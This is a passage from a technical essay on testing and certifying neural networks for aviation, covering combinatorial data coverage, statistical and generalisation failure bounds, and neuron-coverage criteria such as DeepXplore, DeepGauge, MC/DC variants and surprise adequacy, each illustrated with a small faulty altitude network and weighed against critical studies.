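The method comes from ordinary software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. It also reports that tests often cover fewer combinations than engineers might expect. Nearly 7,500 tests that engineers designed by judgement for a NASA spacecraft did not include every pair of values. Handwritten tests at the train maker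 Bombardier covered 78.6 percent of pairs on average, 57 percent of triples and 13 percent of six-way combinations.

The altitude network shows why testing pairs of values matters. The inputs (2, 7) and (7, 2) test each altitude once low and once high, and the network answers both correctly. Pairwise coverage also requires an input with both altitudes high, such as (8, 7), for which the network returns −4 instead of 1. But whether pairwise coverage exposes the fault depends on the threshold between low and high. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that continuous values must be grouped into a finite number of bins before anyone can count combinations. If "high" starts at 3,000 feet, the inputs (2, 2), (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4, 4) cover all four pairs, and the faulty network answers them all correctly.

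Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to driving. Their *k-projection coverage* counts combinations of *k* attributes, but it also lets experts give each value a weight for its importance. The weights multiply. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, the data must include at least nine pictures of rain at night. Experts can also exclude impossible combinations. For 20 attributes with three values each and all weights equal to 1, there are 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (Their formula gives 30,780 triples, though the paper prints 10,260, apparently because someone multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

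A prototype was tested on a detector for cars ahead, using six attributes: the weather, whether the road curves, the number of lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming one. The weather had three possible values and the others had two. A car can't be in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 69 possible pairs of attribute values. Starting from five existing pictures, the prototype repeatedly chose the scene that would add the most new pairs, set it up in a driving simulator, and used a neural network to make the result look more realistic. Six new pictures covered the remaining pairs. However, 72 combinations of all six attributes are possible, so at least 61 of them still had no picture.

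Developers can use the same counts to compare two datasets. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) measure the share of combinations in one set that are missing from the other. When operational data is compared with training data in this way, 0 means that training included every combination that occurred in operation, and 1 means that it included none. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, apply this measure to the detection of aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images lost accuracy on a second set of 10,849 images, while a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. They conclude that the measure could have predicted this surprising result, but this is only one case, and they explained it after the fact.

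### Does good data make a correct network?

NIST suggests that coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether the tests of an autonomous system are adequate, because structural coverage does not apply to many machine learning components. This applies to tests, where someone compares each output with the correct answer, and coverage of the training data is much weaker evidence.

A reviewer for SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference that rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper, objected that tracing requirements to data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection is right, because training reduces the average loss over all the examples and can leave a rare combination wrong. Suppose the altitude network's training set contains 1,000 pairs that the network answers correctly, plus the pair (8, 7), the only example in the part of the domain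 where both altitudes are high. The network is wrong by 5 on that pair, but its average error over the whole set is only about 0.005, far below the tolerance of 0.2.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a basic difference between software and trained models. Many software faults are deterministic, so a test set needs to include the combination that triggers a fault only once. A model learns from repetition, and a single example may not change its behaviour. They therefore measured how often each combination occurred in an open dataset and trained several classical machine learning algorithms on versions with different degrees of imbalance. The imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard measures of attribute importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. This was a pilot study on one dataset, but it does not support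 the hope that some fixed number of examples per combination would be enough. The weights in projection coverage do require repetition, but they come from expert opinion about which scenes are important, not from evidence about how many examples a network needs.

The broadest practical trial so far reached a similarly cautious conclusion. *MLEAP* (2024), by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. One task was to find methods to assess whether data are *complete* (they cover the whole domain) and *representative* (they reflect what happens in operation). The team reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect these two properties. They then tried the most promising methods on small datasets, larger ones, and finally three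 aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft from pictures, and reproducing the tables of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system.

No method they tested could isolate even some of the factors. Most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, so they gave only indirect information that experts had to interpret. They worked better for some kinds of data than for others, and the experiments on speech gave no useful results. The team still found the methods helpful for organising an assessment and dismissed few of them, but recommended against relying on any single one. They also recommended using the trained model to find problems in the data, as well as checking the data against the ODD. Using the model this way is a sensible answer to the reviewer's objection, but it means the evidence about the network comes from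 testing it.

### Recording trial and error

The same reviewer much preferred the part of Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal that covers the architecture and learning configuration, calling it an "excellent combination of design and testing traceability". Engineers rarely derive the architecture and configuration from requirements. They find them by trial and error, and someone who sees only the final network usually can't tell why it has nine layers instead of eight.

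Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing design decisions instead. The developers choose one metric for the quality of the network. They can count some errors as worse than others, for example by tolerating a car mistaken for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian mistaken for a car. They keep every version of the network and link each one to its predecessor and to the metric values of both. For example, they might record that version 12 replaced version 11 because an extra layer raised the metric from 0.91 to 0.93. An assessor can check every step. If the developers change the metric during the project, they have to check the whole chain of versions again.

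A dishonest developer could deliver only the last version and claim that it was a lucky first attempt. To prevent this, an authority could require every project to start with a network from a catalogue of approved simple ones. But the developer could still hide the versions in between and link the final network directly to the simple one. The authority could then limit each step, for instance to one additional layer. Aravantinos and Diehl think this might be too restrictive, because some networks improve only after engineers have added several layers. Companies might also object to handing over a record of every attempt, since it could reveal trade secrets.

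Honest developers can mislead themselves too. Suppose engineers try 100 versions of a network, all with a true accuracy of 95 percent. They test each on the same 10,000 images and keep a version whenever it beats the best score so far. If the versions make their errors independently, luck alone will produce a final score of about 95.5 percent and about four recorded improvements, each of which would look justified in the trace.

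For this reason, engineers normally use one set of data to choose between versions and keep another, the test set, for a single check at the end. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate guarantees about performance on new inputs unless the developers control it carefully. A complete trial-and-error trace would help here, although Aravantinos and Diehl don't discuss this use. If the trace includes the rejected versions, an assessor can see how many networks the developers tried and judge how much to discount the best score.

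### How much can testing show?

A final test on fresh data provides direct evidence about a network, even if its traces are incomplete. If the network fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a bound of one in a thousand.

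Aviation has much stricter targets. For large aircraft, authorities conventionally want a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Establishing a bound of 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of flight, that is 340,000 years, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would collect 3 billion pictures in less than ten years, but successive pictures are almost identical, so they are not independent trials. If engineers retrain the network, they must start counting again because retraining produces a new function.

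One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and perception networks fail far more often than that. In the MLEAP project, the target for detecting aircraft damage was 95 percent accuracy. Galibert and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't specify how the errors in the other 5 percent of cases are distributed. Errors spread evenly across all kinds of damage have different consequences from errors that all involve lightning strikes.

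The trials must also be representative, which conflicts with the goal of covering every combination. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports that images selected to satisfy pairwise, three-way and four-way coverage were spread more or less evenly over the categories, and that they resembled the training data less as the coverage requirement became stricter.

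Suppose rain at night makes up 1 percent of actual driving but 25 percent of such a test set, and a network fails on 10 percent of those pictures and 1 percent of the others. The failure rate would be 3.25 percent on the test but 1.09 percent on the road. Engineers who know how often each category occurs can correct for this by measuring the failure rate in each category and weighting the results by frequency. A representative sample needs no such correction, but it contains few rare scenes. Out of 10,000 random pictures, only about 100 would show rain at night.

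Even a valid bound on a network's failure rate does not trace its output to a requirement for every input. Suppose the third neuron of the altitude network had a bias of −19.6 instead of −10. The network would then exceed its tolerance only when the two altitudes add up to more than 19.8, which happens for one pair in 5,000 if all pairs are equally likely. It would have a 55 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and if it passed, the engineers would correctly conclude that it fails less than once in a thousand trials. But it would still be wrong for two aircraft that are both close to 10,000 feet, which no requirement permits.

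### Bounds from theory

Researchers have also tried to derive guarantees from the training data alone. A network *generalises* if it performs about as well on new inputs as on the examples it learned from, and a generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on the difference. One of the simplest applies when training can choose from a finite number *M* of networks. With *n* independent training examples and 95 percent confidence:

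`true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)`

The bound includes the term ln *M* because the training algorithm uses the examples to select a network. It could have selected one that happens to fit them but fails elsewhere, so the bound has to hold for all *M* networks at once, including the worst. The term grows with *M* because a larger set of networks is more likely to contain one that fits the examples by chance.

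The altitude network has 12 adjustable numbers: the weights and biases of its three hidden neurons and the three output weights. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are at most 2³⁸⁴ possible networks, and ln M is about 266. With 10,000 training pairs, the true failure rate is then at most 12 percentage points above the training failure rate, which is a weak but meaningful guarantee. For a network with a million weights and 60,000 training examples, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,360 percentage points, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100 percent.

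A separate test set avoids this problem. If the developers fix the network before they look at the test data, *M* is 1, and 10,000 test inputs limit the difference to 1.2 percentage points, whatever the network's size. If they instead pick the best of 100 networks fixed in advance, the limit rises to about 2 points.

More advanced bounds treat some possible networks differently from others. Some, for example, depend on the size of the trained weights. Galibert and colleagues tested several kinds and warn that some measures based on weight size are *negatively* correlated with generalisation, so a network with a better value may do worse on new data. In the aviation tasks, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which increased the team's confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks.

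All these bounds also assume that the inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the training examples. If every training pair comes from a flight below 5,000 feet, even a tight bound applies only to flights below 5,000 feet.

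## How is coverage measured inside a network?

Structural coverage measures which parts of hand-written code the tests exercised. Since 2017, researchers have developed counterparts for neural networks that count neurons instead of lines. These measures show which neurons the tests exercised, which an error rate alone does not. A tool runs the test inputs, records every neuron's output, and checks the record against a list of obligations, which are events that should occur at least once during testing. Coverage is the share of obligations the tests meet.

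### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced the simplest measure together with their testing tool, DeepXplore. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold t:

`neuron coverage = neurons with output above t in at least one test / all neurons`

With t set to 0, the test (3, 1) turns on only h1 of the altitude network's three hidden neurons, and (1, 3) turns on only h2. The network correctly returns 2 both times, but coverage is only 67 percent. The uncovered neuron, h3, implements the unintended function. A tester who looked for inputs that turn h3 on would soon find the fault.

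A tester can also reach 100 percent coverage without finding the error. The test input (5.1, 5.0) activates h1 and h3, which completes the coverage, and the network's output is within the tolerance of 0.2. All three tests now pass, but the network still returns 2 instead of 4 for (8, 4).

A higher threshold would help here. The network's error always equals the output of h3, so with t at 0.2, any test that covered h3 would fail. But the tester would need to know about the fault to choose that threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, also criticise how DeepXplore applies its threshold. For each input, DeepXplore rescales a layer's outputs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For (5.1, 5.0), the outputs 0.1, 0 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 1, so h3 would exceed even a threshold of 0.75.

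The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured coverage. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the neuron coverage of ResNet20, a network that classifies small colour pictures, on its standard test set. Coverage was 100 percent at a threshold of 0, 99 percent at 0.5 and 14 percent at 0.75.

Full coverage can also be impossible. If the bias of h3 is −20 instead of −10, no valid pair of altitudes turns it on, so coverage cannot exceed 67 percent even though every output is correct. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could prune neurons that tests never cover. That would remove the useless h3, but it is risky if the tests are poor. If the first aircraft were higher in every test, pruning uncovered neurons would remove h2, and the network would then return 0 for (2, 4).

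### Ranges and rankings

Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.1 and an output of 10 alike. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed criteria that take the size of the output into account. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They use these ranges to define k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, while top-k coverage compares the neurons within a layer:

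```
k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × all neurons)
boundary coverage = (neurons driven above their range
    + neurons driven below it) / (2 × all neurons)
strong activation coverage = neurons driven above their range / all neurons
top-k coverage = neurons among the k most active in their layer
    in at least one test / all neurons
```

K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections, and a test reaches a section if the neuron's output falls inside it. Suppose the training data included altitudes from the whole domain, so that each neuron in the altitude network has a range from 0 to 10, and set k to 10. The three tests (3, 1), (1, 3) and (5.1, 5.0) reach only 5 of the 30 sections. Reaching the top section of h3 requires a test such as (9.8, 9.7), for which the network returns −9.4 instead of 0.1, so full coverage would expose the fault.

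If all training pairs instead came from flights at or below 5,000 feet, h3 always output 0 during training, so its range is a single point and cannot be divided into sections. Boundary coverage still applies, because it requires outputs outside the training range. The tests (8, 2), (2, 8) and (5.1, 5.0) drive h1, h2 and h3 above their ranges, and the network passes all three. Strong activation coverage is then 100 percent, although the tests do not reveal the fault. Boundary coverage is 50 percent, because half of its obligations require outputs below 0, which a ReLU cannot produce.

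Top-k coverage depends on how a neuron's activation ranks within its layer. With k = 1, the tests (3, 1), (1, 3) and (5.1, 5.05) make each hidden neuron the most active one once, and the network again passes all three. Increasing k cannot lower this coverage, since a neuron in the top 1 is also in the top 10. But Usman and colleagues report that coverage for one network fell from 89 percent at k = 10 to 1 percent at k = 1,000, so their tool evidently computes a different measure under the same name.

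Ma and colleagues tried their criteria on three networks for handwritten digits, with 52, 148 and 268 neurons, and two for ImageNet photographs, with 16,168 and 94,059. On the network with 148 neurons, the 10,000 standard test images reached 70.4 percent of the sections when each neuron's range was divided into 1,000 sections (k = 1,000), and 39.7 percent at k = 10,000. Boundary coverage was 9.1 percent. On the largest network, the tests reached 22.8 percent of the sections at k = 10,000. The maximum possible was 50 percent, because there were only 5,000 test images and each image puts a neuron in one section.

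A *top-k pattern* is the combination of the most active neurons from every layer. On each ImageNet network tested, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so counting the patterns was hardly more informative than counting the photographs.

Low boundary coverage is hard to interpret. Usman and colleagues found values between 0.6 and 5.6 percent on the standard test sets of five networks, and concluded that the tests closely resemble the training data. Coverage alone doesn't show whether the tests lack unusual inputs or the training data already include everything unusual that can occur in operation.

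### MC/DC between layers

None of these criteria checks how one neuron affects another. MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure for aircraft software, checks how each condition affects a decision. Applied literally to a network, it treats each ReLU as a decision with a single condition, so it is easy to satisfy. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision whose conditions are the neurons in the previous layer. The tests should then show that each condition neuron can independently affect the decision neuron.

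Their definitions use two kinds of change between a pair of tests. A neuron has a *sign change*, or flips, if its sum before ReLU is negative in one test and zero or positive in the other. A *value change* is any change that the developer considers significant, such as a doubling. Combining the two gives four criteria:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Example: condition, tests and outputs |
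|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | flips, and no other neuron in its layer does | flips | h3: (3, 1) gives 2, (8, 7) gives −4 |
| Value-sign | changes in value, and no neuron in its layer flips | flips | h1: (8, 4) gives 2, (8, 7) gives −4 |
| Sign-value | flips, and no other neuron in its layer does | changes in value without flipping | h3: (7, 2) gives 5, (8, 4) gives 2 |
| Value-value | changes in value, and no neuron in its layer flips | changes in value without flipping | h1: (2, 1) gives 1, (7, 1) gives 6 |

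The examples use the output y as the decision neuron. It has no ReLU, but its value has a sign. For each criterion, the coverage formula is the same:

`coverage = neuron pairs covered by some pair of tests / all neuron pairs considered`

In the sign-sign example, the sum of h3 rises from −6 to 5 while h1 stays on and h2 stays off, and y falls from 2 to −4. A distance can't be negative, so the second output is clearly wrong. But the tests (3, 1) and (5.1, 5.05) cover the same pair of neurons without revealing the fault. Their second output is −0.1, only 0.15 below the correct answer, which is close enough to pass.

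The obligation for h1 and y is much harder to meet. The sums of h1 and h2 are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, so h1 can flip without h2 only if the altitudes are equal in one of the two tests. Both sums are then 0, which Sun, Huang and colleagues count as on. Neuron h3 must also be on in both tests, because y is never negative while h3 is off. The tests (4, 8) and (8, 8) meet these conditions, and the network returns 2 and −6 for them. If the altimeters report in steps of 10 feet, only one possible pair in 1,001 has equal altitudes, so random tests would rarely include one.

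Someone who knows the network can again choose tests that meet the coverage obligations but miss the fault. The tests (3, 1), (5.1, 5.05), (4.95, 5.1), (5.1, 4.95) and (5.05, 5.05) achieve sign-sign coverage for all three hidden neurons and the output, and the network passes all five.

In a large network, an obligation may be unmet because tests are missing or because no test could meet it. Checking whether a given test set meets an obligation is fast, but Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) state in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* that deciding whether any test set could meet it is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

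Sun, Huang and colleagues tried their criteria on ten networks for handwritten digits, with 152 to 378 hidden neurons in three to five layers. They generated tests to meet the obligations and reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7 to 100 percent. The three lowest results came from networks with five hidden layers. Coverage for the other three criteria was at least 93.9 percent.

Standard test sets achieve much lower coverage. Usman and colleagues measured sign-sign coverage of 6 to 44 percent on them, even after grouping neurons to make the calculation manageable. One of their networks, TinyTaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line from 8-by-16-pixel images. Its 7,386 test images reached 68 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 and 28 percent sign-sign coverage.

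### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how much the network's reaction to a test differs from its reactions to the training data. They record the *activation trace* of each input, which is the list of all neuron outputs. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, they find the training input *a* whose trace is closest to that of the new input *x*, among those that the network puts in the same class as *x*. Then they find the training input *b* from any other class whose trace is closest to that of *a*:

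`surprise(x) = distance(x, a) / distance(a, b)`

If the first distance is 3 and the second is 6, the surprise is 0.5. This version needs classes, so it does not suit networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. For those networks, Kim and colleagues estimate how densely the training traces lie around the new trace and define surprise as the negative logarithm of that density.

*Surprise coverage* requires tests with many different degrees of surprise. Engineers choose an upper limit U and divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets:

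`surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test / n`

If the upper limit U is 2 and the range below it is divided into four equal buckets, tests with surprise values of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 fill two of the buckets, so coverage is 50 percent. The upper limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim and colleagues give the example of showing a traffic sign to a classifier of animal photographs. The sign would be unfamiliar to the classifier but irrelevant to testing it. They applied the method to four networks with 320 to 2,208 neurons, two of which steer a car from camera images.

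The altitude network outputs a number, so it needs the density version. Suppose again that all the training flights were at or below 5,000 feet. The trace for (8, 4) is (4, 0, 2), and no training trace has a positive third number, so the input should be very surprising. But to save computation, Kim and colleagues leave out neurons whose outputs hardly vary over the training data, which would exclude h3 because it was always 0. The remaining trace, (4, 0), is the same as the trace for (5, 1), an ordinary training pair.

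Researchers have kept adding coverage criteria. *Themis* (2024), a paper on testing deep learning systems, lists one that counts combinations of neurons within a layer, much like combinatorial coverage of a dataset's attributes. It also lists criteria that follow paths of connected neurons through the layers.

### The number of obligations

The criteria differ greatly in how many obligations they create as a network grows. Here are the numbers for a network with three hidden layers of equal width:

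| Criterion | 10 neurons per layer | 100 per layer | 1,000 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or top-k coverage | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Boundary coverage | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Sign-sign coverage between hidden layers | 200 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Every activation pattern (upper limit) | 10⁹ | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁹⁰³ |

Doubling a network's width doubles the number of obligations for neuron coverage. It quadruples the number for sign-sign coverage, which pairs every neuron with every neuron in the next layer. Surprise coverage has n obligations regardless of the network's size.

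One test can meet many obligations. In k-multisection coverage, each test puts every neuron in one of k sections, so full coverage with k at 1,000 needs at least 1,000 tests even for a small network, but not necessarily many more for a large one. The MC/DC variants require additional computation because they compare tests with each other, and a set of 10,000 tests contains almost 50 million pairs.

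Sun, Huang and colleagues reduce the obligations by considering only the ten largest weights, positive or negative, that lead into each decision neuron. In the table's widest network, this cuts the obligations from 2 million to 20,000. On their ten networks, coverage and the share of tests that exposed errors stayed about the same. For VGG16, a much larger network for photographs, they grouped neurons into sets and sampled 2,000 pairs of sets.

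Meeting an obligation once may not be enough. Usman and colleagues point out that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and that the network behaves differently from test to test because the neurons' values differ. Their tool therefore also records how many tests meet each obligation. These counts can differ considerably between two test sets with the same coverage.

### Generating tests to raise coverage

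When existing tests leave obligations unmet, a tool can search for inputs that meet them. *Gradient search* calculates how a small change to each input number would affect a chosen neuron, then repeatedly moves the input in the direction that activates the neuron. Raising either altitude has the same effect on h3's sum, so the search raises both by 1,000 feet at each step. Starting from (3, 1), it passes through (4, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 4) and reaches (7, 5), where h3 outputs 2. For this input, the network returns 0 instead of the expected 2, so the test fails.

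DeepXplore uses several networks trained for the same task. It changes an input so that a previously inactive neuron turns on and one network disagrees with the others. If two networks assign different classes to the same picture, at least one is wrong, so DeepXplore can find errors without labeled pictures.

*Fuzzing* makes random changes to existing tests and keeps the new inputs that raise coverage as starting points for further changes. DeepHunter, for example, uses changes that should not affect the correct answer. Plain neuron coverage is a poor guide for fuzzing because it doesn't measure partial progress toward activating a neuron. If a fuzzer starts from (3, 1) and changes each altitude by at most 1,000 feet, the sum can't exceed 6, so h3 stays off, coverage never rises, and the fuzzer discards every new input.

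*Concolic testing* alternates between concrete runs and symbolic solving, as the name suggests. DeepConcolic, the tool that Sun, Wu and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. Run the existing tests and choose an unmet obligation, together with the test that comes closest to meeting it.
2. Write down the activation pattern of that test, and change it where the obligation requires.
3. Express the new pattern as linear equations and inequalities. This is possible because a ReLU network computes a linear formula within each pattern.
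4. Use a linear programming solver to find the input that satisfies them and differs least from the original test.
5. Check that the new input is close enough to a labelled example, and add it to the test set.

Suppose the tests are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the obligation is to turn on h3. Starting from (3, 1), the solver must satisfy x1 + x2 − 10 ≥ 0 while keeping the larger of the two altitude changes as small as possible. This gives (6, 4). Because the solver looks for the nearest input, the sum of h3 is exactly 0, which counts as on and brings neuron coverage to 100 percent. But h3 also outputs 0, so the faulty neuron has no effect and the network correctly returns 2.

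These researchers were looking for *adversarial examples*, so small changes make sense. An adversarial example is an input that a network classifies differently from a nearly identical one, and the smaller the difference, the more serious the weakness. Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6 percent neuron coverage on a network for handwritten digits and 85.0 percent on one for small colour pictures, when the solver minimised the largest change to any pixel. DeepXplore reached 81 to 83 percent on the first network and 78 to 83 percent on the second, but it finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours. For sign-sign and boundary coverage, Sun, Wu and colleagues started from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons.

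Solving can take hours even for small networks. The largest digit network that Sun, Huang and colleagues tested has 23,602 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, not counting the input layer. Each call to the solver took between half a second and a second on a laptop, so one call per pair would take three to six hours.

A generated input also needs an expected output. For the altitude network, the requirement gives the expected output for any pair of altitudes. For images, Sun, Wu and colleagues use the label of the nearest labelled image, and the test passes if the network puts both images in the same class. This tests only the requirement that small changes to an image should not affect its classification. In aviation, every added test has to come from a requirement, and no requirement calls for h3.

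## Does high coverage show that a network has been tested enough?

Testers can use coverage to guide the search for new tests or, as certification requires, as evidence that they have tested enough. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage for both purposes, and called it a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage because it varies. A few inputs ran all of the code, but the full standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent neuron coverage on three networks. This variation makes it possible to distinguish between test sets, but it doesn't mean that sets with higher coverage find more faults.

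In the altitude network, whether high coverage shows enough testing depends on how the testers reached it. If they draw pairs of altitudes at random, a pair that turns on h3 has a 96 percent chance of exposing the fault, because the error stays within the tolerance only when the sum is between 10 and 10.2. Coverage of h3 is then strong evidence that the tests would have exposed the fault. But a solver that looks for the smallest change that turns on h3 stops where the sum is barely above 10, for example at (6, 4.1). The error there is only 0.1, so the test passes and misses the fault while reaching the same 100 percent neuron coverage as the random tests.

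### Raising coverage on purpose

Zenan Li, Xiaoxing Ma and colleagues raised an early objection in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Fine-grained criteria divide the possible neuron outputs into a huge number of cells. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout these cells, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not it fills new cells. Li and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had probably credited high coverage with finding failures that the adversarial search would have found anyway.

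In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of coverage more directly. They added a term to the objectives of two existing algorithms for generating adversarial examples, to favour inputs that turn on more neurons. They compared the resulting test sets on how many defects they exposed, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. In most configurations, higher coverage made the test set worse on all three.

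A plausible explanation is that the algorithm is allowed to change an image only slightly, so the more it changes the image to activate extra neurons, the less it can change it to cause an error. The loss of naturalness is also a problem for certification. An image that could never come from the aircraft's camera lies outside the operational design domain, and no requirement defines what the network should do with it. Harel-Canada and colleagues called for a new way to generate tests with all three qualities.

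These results show that neuron coverage is a poor target. It may still be a useful measure of tests chosen for other reasons, which is how DO-178C uses structural coverage.

### Coverage and the quality of the network

Other researchers asked whether networks with better coverage are better networks. The hope was that developers who test a network for high coverage, and retrain it on the failures, will end up with a more robust one, meaning one that small changes to the input are less likely to mislead. Yizhen Dong, Peixin Zhang and colleagues examined this in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), using 100 networks and 25 metrics. They measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items:

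`tau = (pairs in the same order - pairs in opposite order) / all pairs`

The 100 networks form 4,950 pairs. Kendall's tau would be 1 if the more robust network in every pair also had the higher coverage, and close to 0 if coverage were unrelated to robustness. The study found only limited correlation between the two.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) studied the same question and also compared coverage-guided tests with tests from gradient search. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended that work on nine models and four datasets, including satellite images with a higher resolution than the original study's images.

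In the first experiment, DeepHunter altered training images by rotating, blurring or brightening them. Yang and colleagues kept the altered images that the network misclassified and that raised coverage, added them to the training set in stages, and retrained the network at each stage. None of their quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose. This alone is weak evidence, since a measure can dip at some stages and still rise overall.

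Their next experiment isolated the effect of coverage better. They retrained networks on two groups of misclassified images, one that had raised coverage and one that had not, and compared the results on eleven measures of robustness. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were equivalent, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. None was below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, so it does not prove that coverage is irrelevant. But anyone presenting coverage as safety evidence would have to demonstrate a benefit, and this experiment did not provide that evidence.

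Gradient search was also significantly better than DeepHunter at causing misclassifications (p < 0.001). DeepHunter did about equally well whether restricted to changes in pixel values or to changes such as rotation and blurring, so the kind of change does not explain the gap.

One result is more favourable to coverage-guided testing. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on examples from gradient search, accuracy on DeepHunter's tests fell (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's tests also did not fix the failures that gradient search had found. The two methods therefore seem to expose different weaknesses, and a developer who uses only gradient search will miss some. It is unclear whether coverage guidance explains the difference, because none of the five methods compared made DeepHunter's changes without coverage guidance.

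### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of coverage mostly recommend combining it with other evidence. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more positive about coverage than the studies above, and treats criteria that count neurons as complementary to criteria that don't depend on the network's structure. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, also argue that testing gives more assurance when engineers use both kinds of criteria. They add that measures tied to the structure can take a lot of resources, especially because developers retrain a network so often.

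Another response is to weigh neurons by their importance to the network's decisions. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) do this in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, and report that it helps engineers judge whether a test set is varied in meaning. However, a neuron's measured importance depends on the data used to calculate it. If that data included only flights below 5,000 feet, h3 would look unimportant, because it never affects the altitude network's output on those flights.

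Another objection is that the critics tested coverage against the wrong faults. Nearly all these studies count adversarial examples as the faults to find, but a certifier of the airport sign system would also care about ordinary mistakes on ordinary pictures. Little research has checked whether coverage helps find those. This criticism of the negative results is fair, but it also applies to the earlier positive results.

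Combining several neuron-level criteria does not settle the matter, because they can disagree. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could favour test sets, or even choose between networks, according to which has high coverage on most metrics. Here are their figures for three networks, all tested on the same 10,000 digit images:

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
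| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 95.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.8% | 44.2% | 10.6% |

Of the three networks, LeNet-1 has the highest neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 and the lowest at 0.75. LeNet-4 has by far the highest sign-sign coverage, although it ranks last on two of the other measures.

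Usman and colleagues also suggest shrinking a test set if a smaller one achieves the same coverage. This saves time but can remove the tests that fail. Suppose the tests for the altitude network are (1, 3), (8, 4) and (5.1, 5.0), and only (8, 4) fails. Dropping it leaves neuron coverage at 100 percent, since (5.1, 5.0) turns on the same neurons.

### The dispute over NLC

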